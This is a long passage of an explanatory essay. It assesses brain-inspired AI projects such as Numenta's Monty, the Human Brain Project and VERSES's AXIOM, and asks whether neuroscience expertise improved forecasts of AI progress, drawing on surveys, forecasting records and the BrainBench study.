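Hawkins created the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and co-founded Numenta in 2005 to learn how the cortex works and apply that to AI. His theory builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the cortex repeats one basic unit, the cortical column. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he compares the columns to 150,000 grains of rice stacked side by side. He thinks each column learns complete models of objects, so a person has thousands of models of the same coffee cup. He calls this the Thousand Brains theory.

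Each column stores what it learns in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. Suppose a column knows two upright objects, a mug and a can, each 10 cm tall. The mug has an edge at the top and bottom and a handle halfway up. The can has the same edges but is smooth in between. A fingertip touches an edge, moves down 5 cm and feels a handle.

| Guess after the first touch | What should be 5 cm lower | Evidence after feeling a handle |
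|---|---|---|
| Top of the mug | Handle | Rises |
| Bottom of the mug | Nothing | Falls |
| Top of the can | Smooth side | Falls |
| Bottom of the can | Nothing | Falls |

Neither touch is enough by itself, but the two touches and the movement between them identify the mug. With a second finger resting 5 cm below the first, a person could identify the mug without any movement. The columns for the two fingers would combine their possible matches, taking into account the distance between the fingers, and converge on the mug. Hawkins calls this voting, and thinks people are conscious only of its result.

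Neuroscientists dispute the theory's starting point. In a 2005 review, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the cortical column "a structure without a function". Hawkins also extends the theory far beyond physical objects such as cups. He thinks the brain uses reference frames for abstract subjects such as mathematics too.

He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and says people learn one by moving. To get to know a new house, for example, you have to walk through the rooms. He grants in passing that you can also learn things "just by reading a book", which is roughly what a language model does in pretraining.

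### What Hawkins and Numenta said about deep learning

In the 2004 book *On Intelligence*, Hawkins argued that the cortex works by constantly predicting what it will sense next. Language models are also pretrained by prediction, so he anticipated them better in that book than in his later remarks about them.

In 2007 Jeff Hawkins gave neuroscientists a lecture on how biologically inspired principles would drive many of the advances in computing "in the coming decade", according to BrainFacts/SfN's *Jeff Hawkins Answers "Why Can't a Computer Be More like a Brain?"* (2007). Deep learning did transform computing in that decade, and artificial neural networks are biologically inspired, but the inspiration was old. Subutai Ahmad, Numenta's chief executive, complained of this in a 2023 article whose title dates the neuroscience behind AI to the 1950s and 1960s.

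Hawkins's 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, has a chapter called "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". That March, MIT Technology Review ran an article about him under the headline "We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain", which Choe Lab, a university laboratory, reposted the same year. The headline is as strong a necessity claim as any in this debate, but the word "true" makes it almost impossible to test.

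Hawkins was more specific after ChatGPT appeared. He told Sima, in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, that ChatGPT would "forever be limited in what it can do" unless it could explore its surroundings and act on them. He didn't name a task it would be unable to do, and every system has some limits. He also said that a chatbot "can only play back text based on what humans have written". If he meant that language models can't produce new results, their mathematical results in 2026 prove him wrong. "Based on" could also allow for new conclusions drawn from old texts, but then the statement is true of human mathematicians too.

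He expected people to eventually build machines that are intelligent in the same way as people and work similarly to the brain, but he gave no date. According to *AI Isn't Intelligent*, Life with Machines' summary of a later podcast, he argued that deep learning is fancy pattern matching and that true intelligence will emerge only once people understand how the brain works.

In *Today’s cutting-edge artificial intelligence is based on neuroscience*, Ahmad (2023) made the claim that failed most clearly. He wrote that AI professionals were unaware of recent neuroscience and would have to learn about it before AI could "push the boundaries of science and knowledge". Three years later, AI systems were pushing those boundaries, and their developers had mostly not adopted the neuroscience he had in mind. He was more accurate when he wrote that a model will repeat a mistake until someone retrains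 it, a problem that saved notes only partly solve.

### What Monty can do

By 2025 Numenta had divided its work. A Business Wire release announced that the Thousand Brains Project would become an independent nonprofit with seven full-time employees and build "an entirely new form of AI". Numenta would use what it had learned from neuroscience to improve deep learning. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins had described this new AI more modestly in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), as an alternative that would complement deep learning.

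The project's system is called Monty, after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reported its first measured results, from tests on simulated versions of 77 household objects, such as mugs, forks and cracker boxes. Monty's sensor sees only a small patch of the surface at a time. As the sensor moves, Monty keeps a list of guesses, each made up of an object, a rotation and a position on the object, and raises or lowers the evidence for each guess as in the mug example. A mismatch in shape, but not in color, can count against a guess. Monty stops when one guess is far enough ahead of the rest, or after 500 steps.

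During training it saw each object from 14 angles.

| Test condition | Objects recognized |
|---|---|
| Same angles as in training | 98.6% |
| Same angles, with errors added to the sensor readings | 95.1% |
| New angles | 93.0% |
| New angles and sensor errors | 88.1% |
| New angles, sensor errors, and every object colored the same blue | 73.1% |

Guessing would score 1.3%. Monty handles new angles well because it calculates the possible rotations from the first patch it senses, instead of choosing among rotations it has seen before. Its median rotation error was only 4.5 degrees for new angles without sensor errors.

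Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, which process images. After a single view of each object, Monty recognized about 50% of the objects from new angles, while a vision transformer trained from scratch recognized about 30%. A vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at judging their rotation. When the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, Monty forgot very little and the pretrained transformer forgot catastrophically.

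These are good results for so little training, but the comparison favored Monty in several ways. Monty received the three-dimensional location of every patch it sensed, while the transformer received one whole picture with depth information. Monty also makes a separate model for each new object, so learning about a fork can't overwrite its model of a mug. The transformer had no such protection, and it was not trained again on old objects, which is the standard remedy for forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues point out that Monty still needed only about 4 million parameters for all 77 objects, against the transformer's 86 million.

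They also report that training the pretrained transformer took about 528 million times as much computation as training Monty. Most of that computation went into pretraining on more than 21,000 categories of image, while Monty can recognize 77 objects. The computation Monty needs to recognize something also grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, which would become a problem long before it could recognize as many things as a child can.

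A comparison with methods from robotics would have been more informative. Robots have long located themselves on a map by keeping many guesses about their position and updating them after each movement, and Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that their work is closest to such methods. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the theory of the cortex contributed.

Monty can compare its two best guesses, find the spot where they differ most and look there, for example to check whether a possible mug has a handle. This made little difference when Monty could already follow the curves of an object's surface, raising its accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

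*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) criticizes Monty for ignoring the order of its sensations. If a sensor crosses a flat area, a curve and an edge, the features add up to the same total in either direction. But Monty doesn't rely on that total, because it also tracks where each feature is. Ignoring order is an advantage with solid objects, since a mug is the same whichever end the sensor starts from. The objection matters more for things that unfold in time, such as a melody or a door opening.

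In 2025, Monty could not yet handle objects that move by themselves or plan actions that change the world. At a public event that December, recorded in the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), someone asked how soon it could learn language. The project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) lists better modeling of objects made of parts, a working prototype of a link to a physics simulator, and code for a medical ultrasound project. This is reasonable progress for a small team, but none of it tests whether reference frames can support mathematics or conversation. For now, Monty supports a claim about efficiency in recognizing objects.

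### A human brain in ten years

Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, made the promise that is easiest to check. In July 2009 he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that his team could do it in ten years. He meant a detailed computer simulation, which he hoped would help people understand brain diseases. His forecast did not imply that other kinds of AI would fail.

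The European Union chose Henry Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programs in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against it the following year. They objected to how its leaders ran it and doubted that a brain simulation on that scale made sense yet. Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and it shifted toward building shared tools for brain research.

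When the project ended in September 2023, it had spent around €600 million and had not simulated a human brain. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared databases and software called EBRAINS, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. It had also supported two large computers designed to work somewhat like neurons. Markram's separate Blue Brain Project simulated about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2015, roughly one three-millionth of the number in a human brain. The simulation reproduced some patterns of activity found in living tissue, but it wasn't meant to perform any task.

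Projects to simulate the human brain lacked data as well as computer power. Nobody has a list of the human brain's connections, though a supercomputer could store one. By the estimate used earlier for the genome, it would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. The complete map of a fly's brain covers only about 140,000 neurons. A simulation also needs the strength of each connection and the properties of each cell.

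In the wish list of their January 2026 workshop report, Fellous and colleagues, specialists in brain-like computing, put an electronic "twin" based on a complete map of a mouse's brain five years away, one based on a monkey's ten years away, and one based on a human's more than twenty years away. Seventeen years earlier, Markram had promised a human brain in ten. We can learn little from his failure about whether an accurate simulation would be intelligent, because nobody has been able to make one.

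### VERSES and its letter to OpenAI

VERSES, where Karl Friston was chief scientist, tried to build a business on active inference. In December 2023 it published an open letter to OpenAI's board as a full-page advertisement in The New York Times. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. VERSES invoked this promise, saying it had made a breakthrough that would let active inference work at scale.

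The charter's example of when the promise would apply is a project with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By that standard, the letter implied that VERSES would probably succeed by the end of 2025, though the company did not commit to a date. VERSES did not succeed, and OpenAI kept competing. In late 2026 the strongest general-purpose models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

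VERSES did publish a system that others could examine. AXIOM, presented in 2025, learns simple video games by dividing the picture into objects and working out how each one moves and what happens when they meet. The company tested it on ten games, with 10,000 steps of practice in each. AXIOM scored as well as or better than two strong reinforcement learning systems, DreamerV3 and BBF. It had fewer than 2 million parameters, compared with 420 million in the version of DreamerV3 that VERSES used.

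VERSES designed the ten games, and they suited AXIOM. The system starts with the assumption that the screen contains distinct objects that move in fairly simple ways, which is true of the few plain colored shapes in these games. The other systems have to discover objects from the pixels, which takes far more than 10,000 steps. With longer training, DreamerV3 has learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a complicated three-dimensional game, and the AXIOM results include nothing comparable. The AXIOM results are good evidence that the right built-in assumptions greatly reduce the practice a system needs. They don't show that active inference caused the advantage, because a designer could give the same assumptions to a system that simply maximizes reward.

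### Money, chips and incomplete theories

Supporters of these projects can fairly say that their competitors had far more money, and that seven people can't do the work of thousands of engineers at the leading AI companies. But Markram's project had hundreds of millions of euros, and IBM was testing Hawkins's ideas by 2015 (Siegel, 2015, *IBM tries an unproven brain-inspired approach to machine learning*).

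Deep learning also started with little funding. The network that set off the boom in 2012 trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. It beat its rivals by a wide margin on a test that other researchers had designed, and investment followed. Neither Monty nor AXIOM has had a result like that, and a lack of computing can't be the reason, because both need so little. Monty's developers have yet to show that more data and computing would make it much more capable, as they did for transformers.

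Another explanation is that brain-like ideas lacked suitable hardware. Jason Eshraghian, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote in a statement for Fellous and colleagues that brilliant ideas from neuroscience "get lost because they don't map onto GPUs". He wants to "crack the hardware lottery", in which a research idea can win because it happens to suit the available chips. GPUs are good at multiplying large, full tables of numbers. Most neurons in a brain are silent at any moment, but a GPU saves little work by skipping the silent ones unless they form a convenient pattern.

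The transformer's history supports him. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), the computer architect Doug Burger recalls building hardware for recurrent networks, which preceded the transformer and were much harder to run in parallel.

But engineers have built chips for brain-like networks, including those in the two machines that the Human Brain Project supported, and nobody has used them to produce a leading AI model. According to Fellous and colleagues, such chips still handle only small recognition tasks, partly because they rely on memory that costs more than 20 times as much per bit as ordinary computer memory. Eshraghian's explanation could therefore still hold for large networks of spiking neurons, which nobody has tested on suitable hardware that is big enough. It fits the three projects less well. Monty's code runs on an ordinary processor, and Markram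 lacked measurements of the brain, which no chip could have supplied.

Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who has spent decades building brain-inspired sensors and chips, argued instead in the same workshop report that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". He was referring to electronics, where many engineers in his field had imitated neurons with analog circuits, which use continuously varying voltages, while digital chips kept improving and were easier to design and manufacture. He still expects phones and robots to make increasing use of one of the brain's principles, which is to compute only where something has changed.

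The best explanation for how all three projects fared is that their theories were too incomplete for an engineer to build from. The Thousand Brains theory includes a clear procedure for recognizing a mug, but nothing nearly as definite for learning a language. Active inference describes what an agent should minimize, but the designer has to supply the model of the world, which is most of the work. Ahmad told Microsoft Research in March 2026 that no one at Numenta had expected it to take as long as it did. After two decades, he was working to make today's AI more efficient.

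### An idea that did get through

It is hard to find a recent idea from neuroscience in mainstream AI. Fellous and colleagues suggest attention, which they compare to the way surrounding activity changes a visual neuron's response, but a resemblance doesn't show that anyone borrowed it. Their better example is the state-space model, which they describe as loosely inspired by "leaky integrator neurons". Such a neuron adds up its input while its stored total gradually drains away. In its simplest form, the rule is

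hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

where xₜ is the new input, hₜ is the stored total and a sets how much of the old total remains. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, an input of 1 followed by two zeros gives totals of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A state-space model uses many of these totals, which fade at different rates. Its memory stays the same size however long the text is, whereas a transformer has to store a key and a value for every token.

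These models can be traced partly to brain research. In 2019, Aaron Voelker, Ivana Kajić and Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo published the Legendre Memory Unit, a network that grew out of work on how neurons could represent the recent past. Albert Gu and colleagues generalized its mathematics in 2020, which led to the Mamba architecture in 2023. Control engineers also deserve some of the credit, since they had used state-space equations since the 1960s.

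The idea spread only after engineers had adapted it to GPUs. They left out the spikes and kept the update rule simple enough for a GPU to calculate many steps in parallel. In 2025 IBM released Granite 4.0, a set of language models that consist mostly of Mamba layers. Several of them also have a few attention layers, because a total that decays over time preserves the exact wording of a text poorly.

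## Whether neuroscience expertise improved predictions about AI

Zador expected language models to fail, and Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years. Mistakes like these can't show that neuroscientists predict AI worse than other people do, because journalists look for scientists with strong opinions. A neuroscientist who expected language models to work, or who had no idea whether they would, probably never said so in print.

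Suppose that in 2019, 300 of 1,000 neuroscientists and 300 of 1,000 computer scientists thought neural networks would soon stop improving. Someone collecting neuroscientists' mistakes could find 300, which would look damning even though the two groups had done equally well.

### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, both groups would answer the same questions on the same day, and researchers would choose participants without regard to what they had already said about AI. The questions would have deadlines and answers that anyone could check. "Will an AI system win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" meets both requirements, while "Will AI ever truly understand mathematics?" meets neither.

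Researchers could grade the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 7% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86. Someone who gave it 60% would get 0.16. An answer of 50% always scores 0.25, so a group with a higher average would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

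Even if neuroscientists and computer scientists differed in how accurately they predicted AI, knowledge of the brain might not be the reason, since computer scientists probably use AI more. To test whether that knowledge mattered, researchers would have to compare neuroscientists with other scientists who use AI about as much.

### What surveys have asked neuroscientists

Nobody seems to have tested whether neuroscience expertise improved predictions about AI, or published a survey that reports neuroscientists' AI forecasts separately. In the largest recent survey of the field, *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) asked 2,657 neuroscientists about the mind, free will and the future of neuroscience. They did not ask about AI, and they encourage others to fill that gap. About 35% of respondents agreed that a human being is a set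 of functions that different physical materials could carry out. Those respondents have little reason to think that intelligence requires living tissue. But only 1.4% of the researchers contacted responded, and the question was not about when AI might reach general intelligence.

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, mainly about how brains store memories, but also about when scientists would be able to emulate a whole brain on a computer. The median answers were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Markram's deadline of 2019, the field's most famous forecast, was about a century earlier than the median for a human brain. These forecasts are about copying a brain, though, and AI might reach general intelligence long before anyone can do that.

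Surveys of AI forecasts have included few neuroscientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups connected with AI when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Three of the 170 respondents came from biology, physiology or neuroscience.

In their survey, Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, partly to find out whether people who thought "embodied systems" were crucial would expect a longer wait. They found no meaningful correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. If the same was true of neuroscientists, believing that AI needs something from biology would not by itself have led them to predict dates that were too late.

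Without a survey, people must rely on impressions of their colleagues' views, which can conflict. At the August 2025 NeuroAI workshop, Seong Jong Yoo saw a growing consensus that language models were nearing a plateau. In the same report by Fellous and colleagues, Tobi Delbruck called it obvious that recent progress in "symbolic AI" was "just the tip of the iceberg", and believed that most people at the workshop agreed.

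### AI researchers had similar doubts

AI researchers have often been as skeptical as the neuroscientists. In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that gave AI its name. Müller and Bostrom report that 123 participants answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said in more than 50 years, and another 41% said never.

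Many also expected neuroscience to help. In the 2012–13 survey, when deep learning was just taking off, 42% named algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience as a promising route, slightly more than the 40% who named artificial neural networks. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language software, only about 17% thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. About 60% expected results from linguistics or cognitive science to inspire at least one of the leading systems of 2030.

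Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun co-authored the NeuroAI paper that year, although few people had done more to make neural networks that don't resemble the brain succeed. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, most of them AI researchers, whether scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, and 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

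Nobody can tell yet whether that last answer was right, because no AI has the full range of human abilities. People may also disagree about whether "current approaches" included the reinforcement learning that later greatly improved reasoning models. Still, a neuroscientist who said in 2025 that scaling would not be enough agreed with most of the AI researchers who answered.

In January 2026, Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist whose laboratory takes ideas from neuroscience, forecast that human-like AI will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be a language model. Kanan thinks such a system must imagine the results of its actions internally instead of "talking to think". Kanan also considers language models' creativity "limited to mixing old ideas in new ways", but believing that today's models lack several essential things is compatible with expecting researchers to supply them soon.

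### How slow the forecasts were

Other groups' forecasts are better documented. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

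Two earlier forecasts fit this pattern. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, AI experts predicted in 2022 that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. AI did so in July 2025.

| What people forecast | Who, and what they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
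| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Experts: 2030; superforecasters: 2035 | July 2025 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026, by Todd's account, when AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about how fluids move |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
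| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about the two tests, but his guesses were still far too low. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. Neuroscientists who doubted that networks could go beyond their training data relied on a similar idea.

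One of Todd's explanations is that he treated exponential growth as linear. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points each period would bring it to 12% after five periods, while doubling each period would bring it to 64%. Todd also hadn't known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society did better. Todd and most others expected no large change in employment or economic output by late 2026, and there was none. But he was too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026. Some groups also forecast AI's abilities well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Its forecast for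 a test of hacking skills was off by 20 percentage points, again because progress was faster than expected.

The forecasting panel that Todd belongs to also made predictions about general intelligence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as AI that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

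One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. It concerned how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI can complete 80% of the time. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the public's was 3 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey ended, the testing organization METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. This doesn't prove that 2050 is too late for general intelligence, since the same people could be wrong about programming and right about other abilities.

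The panel consists mainly of AI researchers, people in the AI industry, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. The institute doesn't report neuroscientists as a separate group, so nobody can say where they would have ranked. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models progressed faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts had expected, so Zador's surprise at ChatGPT is weak evidence that neuroscientists were worse than other experts at predicting AI.

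### Three neuroscience-trained optimists

Some of the people who expected fast progress had studied brains. Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from University College London, where he found that patients with a damaged hippocampus have trouble imagining new experiences as well as remembering old ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, measured the electrical activity of networks of neurons for a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of machine intelligence, then worked at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London before founding DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

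Legg made the earliest dated forecast of the three in a December 2009 blog post, where he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. His probability-weighted mean was later, 2028, because he thought a long delay was more plausible than a very early success. Hassabis has said that DeepMind's founders saw general intelligence as a roughly twenty-year project, and in 2025 he thought it was five to ten years away. Gizmodo reports that at Davos in 2025, Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

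None of these forecasts about general intelligence has come true yet. The year Legg considered most likely passed without human-level AI, by most definitions. Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027, but in late 2026 robots still struggled with dishwashers and AI agents still chose poor research directions. Even so, the three men predicted the direction and speed of progress much more accurately than most people.

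It is also hard to know what their study of the brain contributed. Legg has said that he based his estimate on the growth of computing power and data. Amodei helped write a 2020 OpenAI paper that found that language models' prediction error falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing. A person could learn about these trends without studying the brain. Hassabis drew on neuroscience more directly, and in 2016 he co-wrote a paper claiming that intelligent agents must have two learning systems. This belief did not make him pessimistic, perhaps because he expected to build whatever was missing.

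Neuroscientists who didn't run companies could be optimistic too. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The impacts of narrow AI will be mostly beneficial*, a self-described expert in neuroscience, neural networks and cognitive architectures expects self-improving general AI within three to 15 years.

Experience building AI seems to explain accurate predictions better than expertise in neuroscience does, but general experience in AI was not enough. The researchers who expected machines to need until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem had all published at leading AI conferences. LeCun has spent his career building neural networks and still argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The more accurate forecasters had close contact with the newest models. The people at DeepMind and Google who told Zador that language models worked had used them, but as far as anyone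 knows, they had no better theory of the brain than he did.

Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, and someone who always predicts it will look accurate whenever progress is fast. Elon Musk wrongly predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI's founders made similar mistakes when progress was slow. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A better test of today's leaders would include years of slow progress.

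### Why knowledge of the brain might not transfer

Daniel Kahneman spent decades documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who made good decisions quickly. In a 2009 paper, they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the subject follows regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters, for example, see many burning buildings, and when they judge that a floor is about to collapse, they soon find out whether they were right.

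By this standard, a neuroscientist can develop good intuitions about why an electrode is picking up noise. It is harder to develop them about questions such as whether AI needs a body, because a claim may go untested for twenty years, and by then the technology has changed. People who train large models are better placed because they can see how performance changed the last ten times someone increased the computing power, and they get the result of the next attempt in weeks or months.

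Philip Tetlock found that expertise can fail badly without such feedback. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. He then spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In a 2005 book, he reported that on average they did little better than guessing and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. They were no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did worst, especially in long-range forecasts about their own subject.

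Neuroscientists tend to have big theories of the brain, and they disagree about what AI lacks much as Tetlock's analysts disagreed about the Cold War. They usually say it lacks whatever they study. Segev studies dendrites and recommended more complex artificial neurons, Momennejad studies planning and recommended an artificial prefrontal cortex, and Damasio studies feeling and recommended machines with something to lose. They could all be right, since a brain has all of these. But the pattern suggests that their specialties influenced their claims at least as much as evidence about AI.

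Tetlock later identified the superforecasters, whose careful use of past events works well in geopolitics, but they were among the slowest to anticipate progress in AI. His work therefore doesn't provide an easy way to improve predictions about AI.

Neuroscientists also have only one kind of example to reason from, and it always combines dendrites, a body and a long evolutionary history, so they can't tell which of these intelligence needs. And knowledge of the brain is far from complete. When Navarro-Peña and colleagues asked neuroscientists what percentage of the brain science has understood so far, the average answer was 32%.

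Some neuroscientists also had a stake in the answer, since a claim that AI can't advance without neuroscience is an argument for funding neuroscience. The workshop's embodiment group hypothesized that general intelligence requires a body, and in the same chapter it called for new training programs and for efforts on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or the Webb space telescope. This does not make the hypothesis false, and AI companies have far more money at stake in the opposite claim. These interests are a reason to look for what each side predicted before anyone knew the result.

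### When language models predicted brain research

Neuroscientists should be at their best when they predict the results of neuroscience experiments. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested such predictions with a benchmark called BrainBench. Each of its 200 questions presents an abstract from a 2023 issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience* alongside a version in which a neuroscientist has changed the result, for example by turning an increase into a decrease, while keeping the text coherent. The task is to pick the original.

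The 171 human experts chose a version and said how confident they were. For the language models, the researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the less surprising one, as the model's answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, which pretraining is designed to minimize. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, the penalties are 0.69 and 3.0, the average is 1.84 and the perplexity is about 6.3.

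| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| All neuroscientists | 63.4% |
| Neuroscientists with the most expertise on the question, by their own rating | 66.2% |
| Average of 15 language models | 81.4% |

Every model beat the human average. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the altered results, so they must have been using the background and methods too. They did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, though they might have done better if early versions of those papers had been in their training data. A separate check for memorized text flagged the Gettysburg Address but not the BrainBench abstracts.

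The comparison is somewhat unfair to the neuroscientists, because it compares individual people with programs trained on a large part of the literature. If five experts judged each abstract independently and each had a 63.4% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 74% of the time, which is much better than one expert but still worse than the models.

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, give a reason to doubt that the models understand the brain better than neuroscientists do. They trained small models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers, and trained others on the same papers with the letters in reverse order. The largest models of both kinds beat the human experts on BrainBench, and the backward ones did at least as well as the forward ones. No person could learn neuroscience from reversed text, so success on BrainBench does not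 require a human-like way of reading. The models may also have learned partly which results tend to get published, which would help them pick out a real abstract without knowing how brains work.

People and models also found different questions hard. The correlation in question difficulty was only 0.15 between people and models, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Each could therefore correct some of the other's mistakes. A follow-up study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found that adding human judgments improved on the models' answers even though the people were less accurate.

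Experts do much better in some other settings. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked 119 experts to predict the results of a large behavioral experiment on emotions and gender. The experts' combined forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.87, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so this forecasting ability appeared within one generation of models.

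BrainBench included no questions about AI, so it can't show whether neuroscientists forecast AI badly. But its results make it less plausible that they would forecast it especially well. Even with years of research experience, neuroscientists did only 13 percentage points better than guessing when they predicted the results of neuroscience experiments, and their advantage is unlikely to be larger for a technology that most of them don't work on. The models' success also counts against the view that a system trained on text can only repeat what people have written, because the results hadn't been published when the models were trained.

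### Diagnosing a weakness without dating its end

Many neuroscientists could reply that they were describing weaknesses in the AI of the time, not making forecasts. Their descriptions were often accurate. Language models planned badly in 2023. At the end of 2026, most language models still didn't learn from use, robots were still clumsy, and no machine matched the brain's range of abilities on 20 watts of power.

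This is a fair defense of papers that describe a weakness and suggest a remedy. It also explains why the expertise didn't help much with forecasting. Knowing that GPT-4 couldn't plan a route was useful, but a forecaster also had to know how soon somebody would fix that weakness and whether the fix would need anything from the brain. Both depended on money, computing and what reinforcement learning could do, and neuroscientists had no special knowledge of these.

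The defense doesn't apply to everyone, because a claim that a method will never work is a forecast about every future year, even without a date. Hawkins said that ChatGPT would "forever be limited" unless it could explore and act, and Zador believed that no language model would be any good without grounding.

Adding a probability and a deadline can make a diagnosis useful to forecasters. For example, someone who believes fixed weights are a serious handicap could give a 70% chance that, by the end of 2030, no AI system without lasting changes to its weights will be able to do a new office worker's job for a full year. Computer scientists could estimate the same probability, and anyone could score the forecasts in January 2031.
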